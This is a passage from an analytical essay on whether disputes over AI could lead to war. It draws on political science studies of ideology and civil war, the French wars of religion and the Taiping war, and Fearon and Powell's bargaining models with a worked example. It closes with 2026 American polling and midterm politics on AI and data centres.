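The long peace in the Empire is perhaps the most useful of these facts for the comparison with AI, because it means that belief was at most one of several conditions needed for war.

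### Whether ideology starts wars

Political scientists compare many countries and conflicts to learn how often disagreement leads to war, because a single century in Europe cannot show this. The best-known study, *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) by James Fearon and David Laitin, examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, in a sample of 161 countries. After accounting for income, it found that countries with several religions were no more likely to have a civil war than countries with one.

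Poverty was a much better predictor. A country with $1,000 less income per person had, on average, about 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in any given year. Rough terrain, a large population and political instability also raised the risk. Fearon and Laitin concluded that civil wars begin where rebels can survive, usually because the government is too weak to police its own territory. Grievances are common almost everywhere, including in the many places where a small band of rebels could not hide from the army for years.

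This is reassuring about the risk of a civil war over AI, because most of the countries that build advanced AI are rich and well policed. But Fearon and Laitin measured how religiously diverse a country was, not how strongly people held their beliefs or whether anyone had organised them to fight. On their kind of measure, France in 1562 would look fairly united. If about one person in ten was a Huguenot, two people chosen at random would have had only about an 18 per cent chance of belonging to different confessions.

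*Bad Religion?* (2016), by Matthias Basedau, Birte Pfeiffer and Johannes Vüllers, examines more specific religious factors in 130 developing countries from 1990 to 2010. It found that armed conflict was more likely to begin where religious divisions overlapped with others, such as ethnic ones, and where religious leaders called for violence. This fits the contrast between slavery and abortion in the United States. It also suggests that the number of people who disagree about AI matters less than whether their disagreement overlaps with other divisions.

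Religion is also absent from most civil wars. Monica Duffy Toft, in *Getting Religion?* (2007), counted 133 civil wars between 1940 and 2000 and classed 42 of them, nearly a third, as religious. In somewhat more than half of the 42, or roughly a fifth of all the civil wars, the two sides fought over whether a religious tradition should govern the country or a region of it, as in Sudan. Toft called religion central in these wars and peripheral in the rest, where the sides merely belonged to different religions, as in the former Yugoslavia.

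A fifth of all civil wars were about religion, but the relevant figure for predicting a war over AI is the share of religious disputes that became wars. Nobody has a complete list of religious disputes, since most end in nothing worse than an argument or a lawsuit, but that share must be far smaller than a fifth.

Differences of religion also seem to explain little about wars between states. In *Identity and Conflict* (2006), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that states with similar cultures were, if anything, more likely to fight each other. The rivalry between the Valois of France and the Habsburgs fits this pattern. Both were Catholic, but Macmillan's *Dynastic Wars*, a textbook account, describes them as "implacable enemies" from 1494 to 1559.

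Differences of belief also seem to matter less when rulers face a more pressing enemy. Murat Iyigun tested this in *Luther and Suleyman* (2008), using records of conflicts from 1401 to 1700. Catholic and Protestant forces fought each other less often when the Ottomans were campaigning in Europe. Ottoman conquests in the sixteenth century reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans, religious or not, by about a quarter. Charles V's truce with the Schmalkaldic League in 1532 fits this pattern.

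John Owen gives the best reason to think that ideology can nevertheless set states against each other. In *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), he collected about 200 cases since 1510 in which one state used force to impose or protect a form of government in another. They include Catholic and Protestant interventions in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, monarchies and republics overthrowing each other after the French Revolution, and the communist, fascist and liberal interventions of the twentieth century. The cases cluster in these periods, when people in many countries disagreed over the same question about how to govern.

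Owen argues that a revolution or succession crisis in one country encourages sympathisers in others. A government then has reason to intervene even if its rulers are not fanatics, because it fears a similar revolt at home and does not want its neighbour to join a rival camp. This plausibly explains Spain's involvement in France after 1584, when a Protestant became heir to the French throne.

But Owen's count is a limited guide to risk. He includes only cases in which states used force, and in many of them the war had already begun for other reasons. The Allies, for example, imposed democracy on West Germany after 1945 but had not gone to war to do so. The clustering of cases is more persuasive than the total, because great powers were often rivals throughout these five centuries, while forcible regime change came in waves.

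### Whether ideology makes wars longer or deadlier

There is stronger evidence that ideology prolongs wars once they have begun. In *Fighting with Faith* (2007), Isak Svensson used Uppsala University data to study every pairing of a government and a rebel group that fought between 1989 and 2003. The two sides were less likely to negotiate a settlement if either made explicitly religious demands, but not if they merely belonged to different religions.

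This is one of the more useful findings for the dispute over AI because it separates people's outlooks from their demands. Two groups with very different outlooks may still strike a deal over money, land or seats in parliament. It is much harder to compromise on a demand that God's law govern the whole country. People can bargain over some demands about AI, such as licences or safety tests, but a demand that nobody anywhere build a certain machine is closer to the religious kind.

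Desirée Nilsson and Svensson later found in *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies* (2021) that civil wars in which rebels made Islamist demands were also more likely to break out again. Toft found that religious civil wars tended to last longer and kill more civilians than others.

But causation may partly run the other way. Toft argues that leaders who are in danger of losing power often adopt religious language to win recruits and foreign money, and then try to appear more pious than their rivals. If so, some wars became religious because their leaders were already desperate, and religion was not what made those wars hard to end. Researchers can compare wars of similar size and length, but they cannot easily measure how desperate a leader felt.

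Secular beliefs can have a similar effect. Laia Balcells and Stathis Kalyvas compared Marxist rebels with other rebels in a working paper, *Revolutionary Rebels and the Marxist Paradox* (2015). The Marxists fought longer wars with more battle deaths, yet they were more likely to lose. Balcells and Kalyvas attribute their endurance to discipline, political training and close ties with civilians. Money and weapons from the Soviet Union and its allies also helped, so doctrine was not the only thing that kept them fighting.

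Foreign believers lengthened the French wars too. Benedict counts five times that the Calvinist rulers of the Palatinate sent troops to help the Huguenots, who he thinks would almost certainly have lost several of the wars without them. Spanish help for the Catholic League prolonged the last war by several years. In both cases, foreign help kept the war going by saving the losing side. Spain also had political motives, since it wanted a weaker France and hoped to put a Spanish princess on the French throne.

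### Whether ideology decides who joins which side

At least at the start of the French wars, religion predicted a nobleman's side better than his family did. If the wars had been mainly a contest between noble families, allegiance should have followed family and patronage, but Benedict reports that historians who tested this found that such ties explained little. The Guise and Montmorency families were the great rivals at court, yet in 1562 their heads joined the same Catholic coalition. The Huguenots' leaders came from junior branches of the Bourbon and Montmorency families and fought against the heads of their own houses.

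The churches also turned members into soldiers. Between 1560 and 1562, French Calvinist synods and leading Calvinist ministers in Geneva helped to raise money and men. Catholic brotherhoods in Burgundy required members to own weapons, and the pope offered full indulgences to Catholics in Toulouse who joined a new association to fight heresy. An army is much easier to raise from people who already meet every week, trust each other and pay into a common fund. Religion may contribute more to war by organizing people in this way than by making them fanatical.

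Later the sides divided less neatly by religion. In the war of 1574–76 the Huguenots allied with discontented Catholic nobles, and a Venetian ambassador remarked that the rebels hardly spoke of religion. After 1589 many Catholics fought for a Protestant king against the Catholic League. As a war goes on, people acquire new enemies and new debts, and it becomes harder to predict from the original quarrel who will fight whom.

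Modern evidence on alliances is also mixed. Fotini Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) examined civil wars with three or more sides, including those in Afghanistan and Bosnia. It found that armed groups changed partners according to who was winning, then used shared religion or history to justify the change. *Networks of Cooperation* (2019), by Emily Kalah Gade, Michael Gabbay and colleagues, found however that Syrian rebel groups with similar ideologies were more likely to carry out attacks together, while their relative strength explained little. Perhaps ideology matters more when several groups are fighting the same government, and less when each group is trying to avoid being on the losing side.

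People can also fight for an ideology they do not hold. Jonathan Leader Maynard points out in *Ideology and Armed Conflict* (2019) that some fighters are sincere believers, but others conform to the people around them or use the ideology to get something else. A movement can therefore go to war without a majority of fanatics, but it needs enough of them in charge and a setting in which everyone else finds it safer to go along.

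### The Taiping war

Most of the beliefs in these studies were old when the fighting began, and the Reformation was almost thirty years old when German princes went to war over it. The belief behind the Taiping war in China was newer. Hardly anyone had heard of it in 1843, but its followers had formed an army by 1851. The quarrel over AI may therefore not be too new to cause a major war.

Its founder, Hong Xiuquan, was a village teacher in southern China who kept failing the examination for government office. After one failure, in 1837, he fell ill and had visions of an old man in heaven who told him to kill demons. In 1843 he read a Christian pamphlet closely and decided that the old man was God and that he himself was Jesus's younger brother. Jonathan Spence tells the story in *God's Chinese Son* (1996). A friend of Hong's carried the message into the hills of Guangxi province and founded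 the Society of God Worshippers there.

By 1850 the society had between 10,000 and 30,000 members. Many were Hakka, a minority who were fighting their neighbours over land, and some joined mainly for protection. Government troops tried to break up the movement late that year and lost. In January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Heavenly Kingdom of Great Peace, about fourteen years after his visions and less than eight years after he had interpreted them. Two years later his armies captured Nanjing, one of the largest cities in China, and held it until 1864.

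Most historians put the death toll at 20 to 30 million, largely from hunger and disease. The Chinese historian Cao Shuji estimates more than 70 million by comparing population figures from before and after the war. His method relies on incomplete local records, and deaths are hard to separate from the population lost because people fled or children were never born. Even the lowest estimate is twenty times the threshold for a major war and nearly 5 per cent of China's population at the time.

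Belief contributed to this war in ways that poverty and land feuds alone could not have. It united villagers who had no prince or provincial government behind them. Members put their property into a common treasury and obeyed strict rules against opium, alcohol and looting, which made them better soldiers than many government troops. Hong also taught that the Manchus, the people of the ruling Qing dynasty, were demons, and his followers massacred the Manchus of Nanjing when they took the city.

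Belief also mobilised the other side. Zeng Guofan, the official who raised the army that eventually defeated the Taiping, appealed to educated Chinese to defend the teachings of Confucius against people who burned temples and books. Many landowners who had little affection for the dynasty paid for his troops. Britain and France helped defend Shanghai in the 1860s, but by then the war had lasted about ten years.

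The war also depended on the government being too weak to stop it. Guangxi was poor, mountainous and full of bandits, and the Qing dynasty had lost a war with Britain in 1842. Fearon and Laitin linked much the same conditions to civil wars a century later. In the same period the Nian rebels in northern China and Muslim rebels in Yunnan fought long wars against the dynasty without following Hong, so China would probably have had serious rebellions even if he had passed his examination. But none of the others came as close to overthrowing the dynasty, and it is hard to see what besides Hong's beliefs would have turned a quarrel among hill villages into a rival state that ruled millions of people.

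## Why a dispute with a deadline is harder to settle

The Taiping war shows how quickly belief can produce an army, but most armed rivals still settle their disputes without fighting. They have good reason to, because war kills people and destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided. One reason they sometimes fail to reach a settlement both would prefer is that a side that expects to be much weaker later has reason to distrust any bargain it makes now. This could make a dispute over AI harder to settle than one over abortion.

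### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two rivals who must divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. A split of $31 and $69 would leave both better off than fighting.

The same reasoning works for any odds. Suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause A and B losses worth the shares a and b of whatever they are fighting over. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both sides do better than war under any split that gives A between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range has a width of a + b, the total losses from the war. In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and a and b are both 0.2, so the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

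Bitterness narrows the range of possible deals but does not eliminate it. Because a and b measure each side's losses from war as a share of the stake, they shrink as people care more about winning. If the rivals valued victory ten times as much, each side's losses from the same war would equal only 2 per cent of the stake, and the range would run from 0.48 to 0.52. That would leave them much less room for error.

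This result assumes that each side acts as a single rational decision-maker, does not enjoy gambling with its own survival, and suffers the harm of the wars it starts. Real leaders often avoid that harm, since most of the dead are soldiers and civilians. Fearon accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics also cause wars, but he wanted to explain why even rational leaders might fight. He considered three reasons: private information, indivisible issues and commitment problems.

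### Bluffing

Each side knows more about its own strength and determination than the other does, and has reason to exaggerate or hide them. If both rivals in the example are certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

Talking does not always correct such mistakes. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance, provided it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how well they had trained their army. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining it in detail would have given away the plan of attack.

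AI developers have similar reasons to mislead people. A company may overstate its progress to investors and understate it to a public that wants the work stopped. A government is unlikely to publish what its best system could do in a war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that ignorance explains the longest wars, because after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's strength quite well. He also points out that learning more can make war more likely. By the summer of 1939, the British government understood Hitler's aims better than it had a year earlier and had concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. The talks between supporters and opponents of AI that Notaro recommends would therefore help if each side has exaggerated what the other wants, but much less if both have understood correctly.

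### Stakes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to have only two possible outcomes. Fearon mentions abortion as a possible case, though he is not wholly convinced, and de Garis thinks the decision whether to build artilects is another. But rivals can often compromise by paying each other, linking one dispute to another, taking turns or drawing lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

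Powell argues that two sides could reach a deal even over a truly indivisible stake. Suppose the opponents of AI would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over a permanent ban. A lottery that gave them the same chance of getting the ban would leave both sides' chances unchanged and spare them the war. But supporters who lost the draw could keep building AI in secret, and opponents who lost could still fight. For Powell, the real obstacle is that neither side can bind itself to accept the result.

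Elections are a little like this kind of lottery, except that they happen repeatedly. Americans who lose an election over abortion might behave differently if a single vote settled the question forever.

### Promises that will not last

Commitment problems, such as the South's doubts about whether Lincoln's promise would last, are the main explanation for why rational governments fight preventive wars. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have been willing to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

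According to Fearon, the weakening side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Slaveholders had this kind of fear in 1860.

Most discussion of a war over AI, including de Garis's, assumes that opponents fear extermination. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an online essay from 2023, argues that machines that did exactly what their makers wanted could also provoke an attack. Whoever built such a machine could impose their values on everybody else, and some governments might go to war to prevent that. If this is right, Hall and Goertzel's hopes for friendly machines offer little reassurance, because the owner of a friendly machine could still use it to impose their values.

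The advantage of a surprise attack creates a related problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell shows that this is also a problem of shifting power, since a side that passes up the chance to strike first gives its rival that chance. De Garis's Terrans, who could destroy the Cosmists in a first strike, would face the same temptation. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself, because rivals usually live in peace for years with the same weapons before a crisis begins.

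### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how a deadline can turn a dispute with an obvious compromise into a war. Suppose that supporters and opponents of AI both have armies and are quarrelling over who controls its use. The numbers are invented, and the example rests on these assumptions:

- Control is worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow.
- A war today decides who has control in both periods.
- War costs the opponents 0.1 whenever they fight it.
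- The opponents would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow, because the supporters' research continues in the meantime.
- Tomorrow the supporters make a final offer, and the opponents can only accept it or fight.

If the opponents fight today, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the most the supporters can give them today is full control, worth 1. But tomorrow a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the opponents, so the supporters will offer them no more than that, whatever they promised earlier. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the opponents, so they fight.

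| Case | Opponents' chance today | Opponents' chance tomorrow | Value of fighting today | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall in power | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| Smaller fall | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Deal possible |
| Verified halt | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | Deal possible |

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives a general rule for a model of this kind. If both periods count equally, war follows when the rising side's chance of winning more than doubles. The supporters' chance more than doubles in the first row of the table, from 0.3 to 0.8, but not in the second, where it rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

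Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the opponents could make the final offer tomorrow, and war would also leave the supporters 0.1 worse off, the opponents could hold out for 0.3. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to them, the same as fighting.

How much people value the future matters even more. If tomorrow counts for twice as much as today, opponents with an even chance of winning today have reason to fight, since fighting is worth 1.4 and peace 1.3. Concern for future generations makes war more attractive here, though people usually see it as a reason for restraint. De Garis's Terrans would be in this position, since they have roughly even odds now and think humanity's whole future is at stake.

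A destructive enough war is not worth fighting, whatever the odds. In one version of Powell's model, war permanently destroys a share d of the stake. When both sides care a great deal about the future, the weakening side fights only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d / (1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the stake, and no fall is large enough if it would destroy half. This is somewhat reassuring where both sides have nuclear weapons. But d is the loss as the decision-makers see it, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone may think that even a ruined world would keep most of its value.

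### Bargaining over power itself

The verified halt in the table works because it changes the future odds of winning a war as well as the current terms. Chadefaux shows that the two sides in his basic model never fight if they can bargain over the sources of their power. The supporters gain from such a bargain too. If war would reduce their payoff by 0.1, they can expect only 0.5 from fighting. Under a halt, they could give the opponents 1.3, as much as the opponents could expect from fighting, and still keep 0.7.

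On the same figures, peace is worth more to the opponents than war as long as the halt has a better than 40 per cent chance of holding. De Garis thinks his Terrans would accept only zero risk, but going to war would not give them that, because in this example they would lose three times in ten.

Governments have made bargains of this kind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, and the Americans scrapped battleships they were still building. Chadefaux thinks the treaty eased a dangerous rivalry, although Japan abandoned it in the 1930s. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority that could monitor production and fine rule-breakers. West Germany could grow richer, and France would have early warning if the Germans began to rearm.

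A halt to AI development would be harder to arrange than either. Battleships are useful only for war, so the Americans gave up little else when they scrapped theirs. Advanced AI may also bring profits and new medicines, some of which a government would have to give up. Chadefaux makes a similar point about China, which might refuse to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. He also notes that a state cannot hand over its knowledge or experience. Inspectors could close a data centre, but the engineers would still know how to build the next system.

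Somebody would also have to police the halt for as long as the danger lasted. Powell shows that the cost of guarding against a rival can become a motive for war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States paid for deterrence for decades without attacking, so this motive does not always lead to war.

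### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

In the worked example, power shifts regardless of what the two sides agree on. But many real bargains over AI would be about how capable a system people may build, so each concession to the supporters would itself make them stronger. Fearon (1996) studied this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using two states that bargain over territory, where land gained now helps a state win more later.

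Fearon found that the weaker state does not fight at once, even if the first concession leads to a second, as long as each small concession changes the military odds only slightly. The stronger state takes a little at a time and never asks for enough to make war worthwhile for the weaker one. In some versions of his model the two reach a stable balance, and in others the weaker state slowly disappears. War becomes possible when a small concession brings a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might.

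If AI improves in small steps, its opponents may therefore lose the argument gradually, without reaching a point where fighting makes sense. De Garis's listener in Melbourne imagined something similar, though he expected people to be content with the result. A sudden advance, such as a system that could do the work of a whole research laboratory, would be more dangerous. Powell thinks only a fairly large jump would guarantee war, because it would have to pass the same threshold of d / (1 − d).

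Chadefaux adds that even smooth change can lead to war if the rising side is less patient than the declining one. An impatient side will not give up much now for peace later. This may apply to a contest between companies that need to repay investors within a few years and opponents who worry about the next century.

### Whether the dispute over AI has a deadline

The abortion dispute has no comparable deadline. Opponents of abortion believe that more people die with every year of delay, which gives them a reason to hurry. But losing this year does not make them permanently weaker, as their victory in 2022 showed. In terms of the worked example, their chance of winning tomorrow is about the same as their chance today.

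The dispute over AI has a deadline if more capable AI gives its owners a lasting advantage over everyone else. That advantage could come from weapons, wealth or machines that improve themselves faster than anyone can respond. Even then, there are several reasons to doubt that the opponents would fight.

Most opponents of AI have no armed force, so their chance of winning a war is already tiny. If that chance were 0.05 today, fighting in the worked example would be worth nothing to them, and they would do no worse by accepting a peace that gave them nothing. They can also turn to lawful politics, and a movement that might win an election has little reason to start a war it would almost certainly lose. This counts strongly against a civil war over AI, but less against a war between states or attacks by individuals, who can kill people without any prospect of winning a war.

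People also disagree about when the deadline is, or whether one exists. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher and the median expert's forecast are more than twenty years apart, and an opponent who accepts the later date has decades to persuade people. The advantage also might not last. If other governments could copy each advance within months, a hostile one could catch up and regain its chance of winning. But disagreement about the deadline can make a settlement harder, because supporters who see no deadline have no reason to offer a halt and may not take their opponents' threats seriously.

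Uncertainty often favours waiting. Suppose the opponents in the worked example think research has an even chance of stalling, which would still leave them a 70 per cent chance of winning tomorrow. Peace could then offer them 1.35, slightly more than the 1.3 they expect from war. Waiting also lets them change their minds, which they cannot do once a war has started. But the argument for waiting fails if the decisive advance could happen inside a laboratory with no outside warning, and some of them might then prefer to act too early rather than too late.

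Finally, a victory might not last. The worked example assumes that war settles the question in both periods, but Charles V's victory over the Lutheran princes lasted only five years. Destroying today's laboratories might delay AI by only a few years. If winning gave the opponents control only for today and left them just as weak tomorrow, fighting would be worth 0.7 to them, far less than peace.

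### Letting each territory decide

Letting each territory choose for itself, as German princes did after 1555, would avoid some of these problems. Each side would have to leave the other alone, which is easier to check than a promise to share control. Whether this could settle the dispute over AI depends on what people are worried about.

| Worry | Would local choice help? | What it would leave unsolved |
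|---|---|---|
| Noise, water and electricity use at data centres | Mostly | Neighbouring areas may share the same river or power grid |
| AI in schools | Yes | Pupils can still use it at home |
| Loss of jobs | Partly | Companies elsewhere may use AI to undercut local ones |
| A rival state gaining a decisive lead | No | The rival would choose to go ahead |
| A system that escapes human control | No | Any territory could build it, and everyone would be at risk |

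The last two worries are the most likely to set armed governments against each other. Someone who believes that one developer anywhere endangers everyone would not be satisfied with the right to ban AI in their own country.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold this belief in its plainest form. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superhuman AI, and they want a worldwide halt. Some supporters of AI also hold a version of this belief. They think AI built by the wrong developer would endanger everyone, so their own country must build it first. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* describes this as a common argument for speeding up, and says people will give up powerful AI only if nobody else can have it.

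Others reject the belief. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. A reader who replied to *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argued that if Google built a system that served only Google, another company could sell one that served its customers. This competition would protect people only if the second company had time to respond, which it might not have in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly make themselves more capable. The same reader suspected that the disagreement was really about such an explosion.

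A workable settlement might therefore allow local choice over ordinary uses of AI and set a common limit on the most powerful systems. Local choice could satisfy many people whose objections are about schools, jobs or nearby data centres, leaving a militant movement fewer people to recruit. The common limit would still need inspectors whom both sides trusted, and it would have to cover countries that saw no danger in exceeding it.

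## Supporters and opponents of AI inside countries today

A war over AI would need organised sides, and so would a settlement, because the sides would have to agree to it and keep it. Most American adults are uneasy about AI, but comparatively few seem to want it stopped altogether, and many of those who are uneasy use it themselves. Even so, in 2026 there were shootings, a firebomb, and threats against local officials over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems.

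### What the public thinks

Sixty-four per cent of American adults think AI is developing too quickly in their country, a quarter think the pace is about right, and only 8 per cent think it is too slow. These results come from a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

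People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want to stop it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In the poll, 57 per cent of adults said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, but half said it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and about as many saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier.

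A third of American adults is more than 80 million people. If they all feared extinction as strongly as the campaigners for a worldwide halt do, it would be hard to explain why so few have joined the campaign. Many probably hold the belief loosely, as some people who call abortion murder may do.

One Republican voter in Georgia has mixed views on AI that would make her hard to recruit for either side of a war over it. She told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, but she also worries about what it knows about her. She wants both the government and the companies to be accountable for AI, and regards data centres as "necessary evils".

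Strong views on AI, however, are mostly negative. In the October poll, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and only 2 per cent called it extremely good. De Garis's lecture audiences, by contrast, divided about evenly over whether to build artilects.

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on every question in the table below. The Georgia figures come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), an October telephone survey of 1,000 likely voters.

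| Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI carries a high risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| The government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | Nearly 70% | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Opposed to more data centres for AI (Georgia) | 61% | 79% | 47% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

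The parties differ by 16 to 32 percentage points on AI, and by more on abortion. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 85 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, a gap of 44 points.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans over AI may be growing. In 2025, Pew found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pew and YouGov asked different questions, so the wording may explain some of the apparent change.

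Opinion on AI varies at least as much between countries as within them. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to 50 per cent in the United States and Italy.

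### Whether the parties are taking sides

The parties normally write national platforms only in presidential election years, so the 2026 campaigns are a better guide to where they stand. Many Democrats ran against the AI industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democratic candidates in Texas and Ohio, where many data centres are being built, appealed to voters' unease about the buildings and defeated Republican incumbents. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the issue helped shape important races in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress.

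Technology money went mostly to Republicans. Miller and colleagues report that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to the party. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, also mainly to Republicans. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If these trends continue, a person's party could come to predict their view of AI, as it came to predict views on slavery in the 1850s. That would make the dispute more dangerous, because conflicts are more likely where divisions overlap.

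But opposition to AI is also strong on the right. On 18 July protesters gathered against 120 data-centre projects in 37 states. The right-wing group Humans First organised the protests, and left-wing activists joined in. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* compares the mood at one New Jersey protest to both the conservative Tea Party and the left-wing Occupy Wall Street. About half of Republicans oppose new data centres in the country. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the October poll, notes that some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's policy.

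Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

It is also unclear how many votes AI changed. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, whatever the main issues are. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

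The most expensive contest specifically over AI was between two political funding networks that both want more of it. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and Brockman help to fund, wants light national regulation. Public First, whose backers include the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First at least $63 million, and calls both promoters of AI.

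Each network backed candidates from both parties, and their largest contest was a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost that primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Overall, Public First won 10 of its 17 congressional races, while Leading the Future won at least 41 of 48, though many of its candidates were in safe seats.

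The networks became more cautious as the election approached. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes this to a backlash in both parties. By his count, which HR NEWS summarises, they put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that such groups mainly disagree about whether national rules should override state laws on AI. Congress could settle that with an ordinary compromise, such as setting a national minimum and letting states go further, so the dispute is much milder than one between Cosmists and Terrans.

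### Who belongs to each camp

Most of the organised support for AI comes from AI companies, their investors and the Trump administration. A smaller group of writers and engineers, who call themselves accelerationists, think that almost any attempt to slow the technology is harmful. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that slowing AI will cause deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Supporters of AI, like its opponents, can therefore accuse the other side of killing people. Defenders of slavery were less able to make that accusation.

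The opponents are harder to describe as one camp. Campaigners at one end fear human extinction. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt work on the most powerful systems. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. In October 2025, people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Obama, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it.

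Most local opponents of data centres have more immediate concerns. Voters in Georgia mentioned the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use. The Week's *AI* reports that opposition stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of American data centres in two years. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved one. Because opponents can often win through local politics, they have little reason to take up arms.

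Labour unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over this, and the contract that ended the strike limited how studios could use AI to write scripts. Religious critics are more varied. Pope Leo XIV said soon after his election in 2025 that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour, but the Catholic Church does not demand that engineers stop working on it.

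These groups can protest together, but a deal that satisfied one might do nothing for another. A union contract, for instance, would not lower electricity bills or reduce the risk of extinction.

Some people belong partly to both camps. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and several industry leaders later called for steps to slow AI down. Such people make a clean split less likely, because each side has friends and colleagues on the other. But an insider who gave up on lawful methods could do much more damage than an outside protester.

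### Whether the camps resemble religions

Commentators have called the quarrel between accelerationists and safety campaigners a religious schism. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, thinks the comparison has some historical basis. Both sides expect a moment beyond which everything recognisably human may disappear. Christian thinkers expected a similar climax to history, and they too disagreed about whether to hasten it or hold it off. Moynihan compares the accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who tried to become divine by throwing off moral restraint. He likens fears of an uncontrollable machine to late medieval worries about a God of unlimited power.

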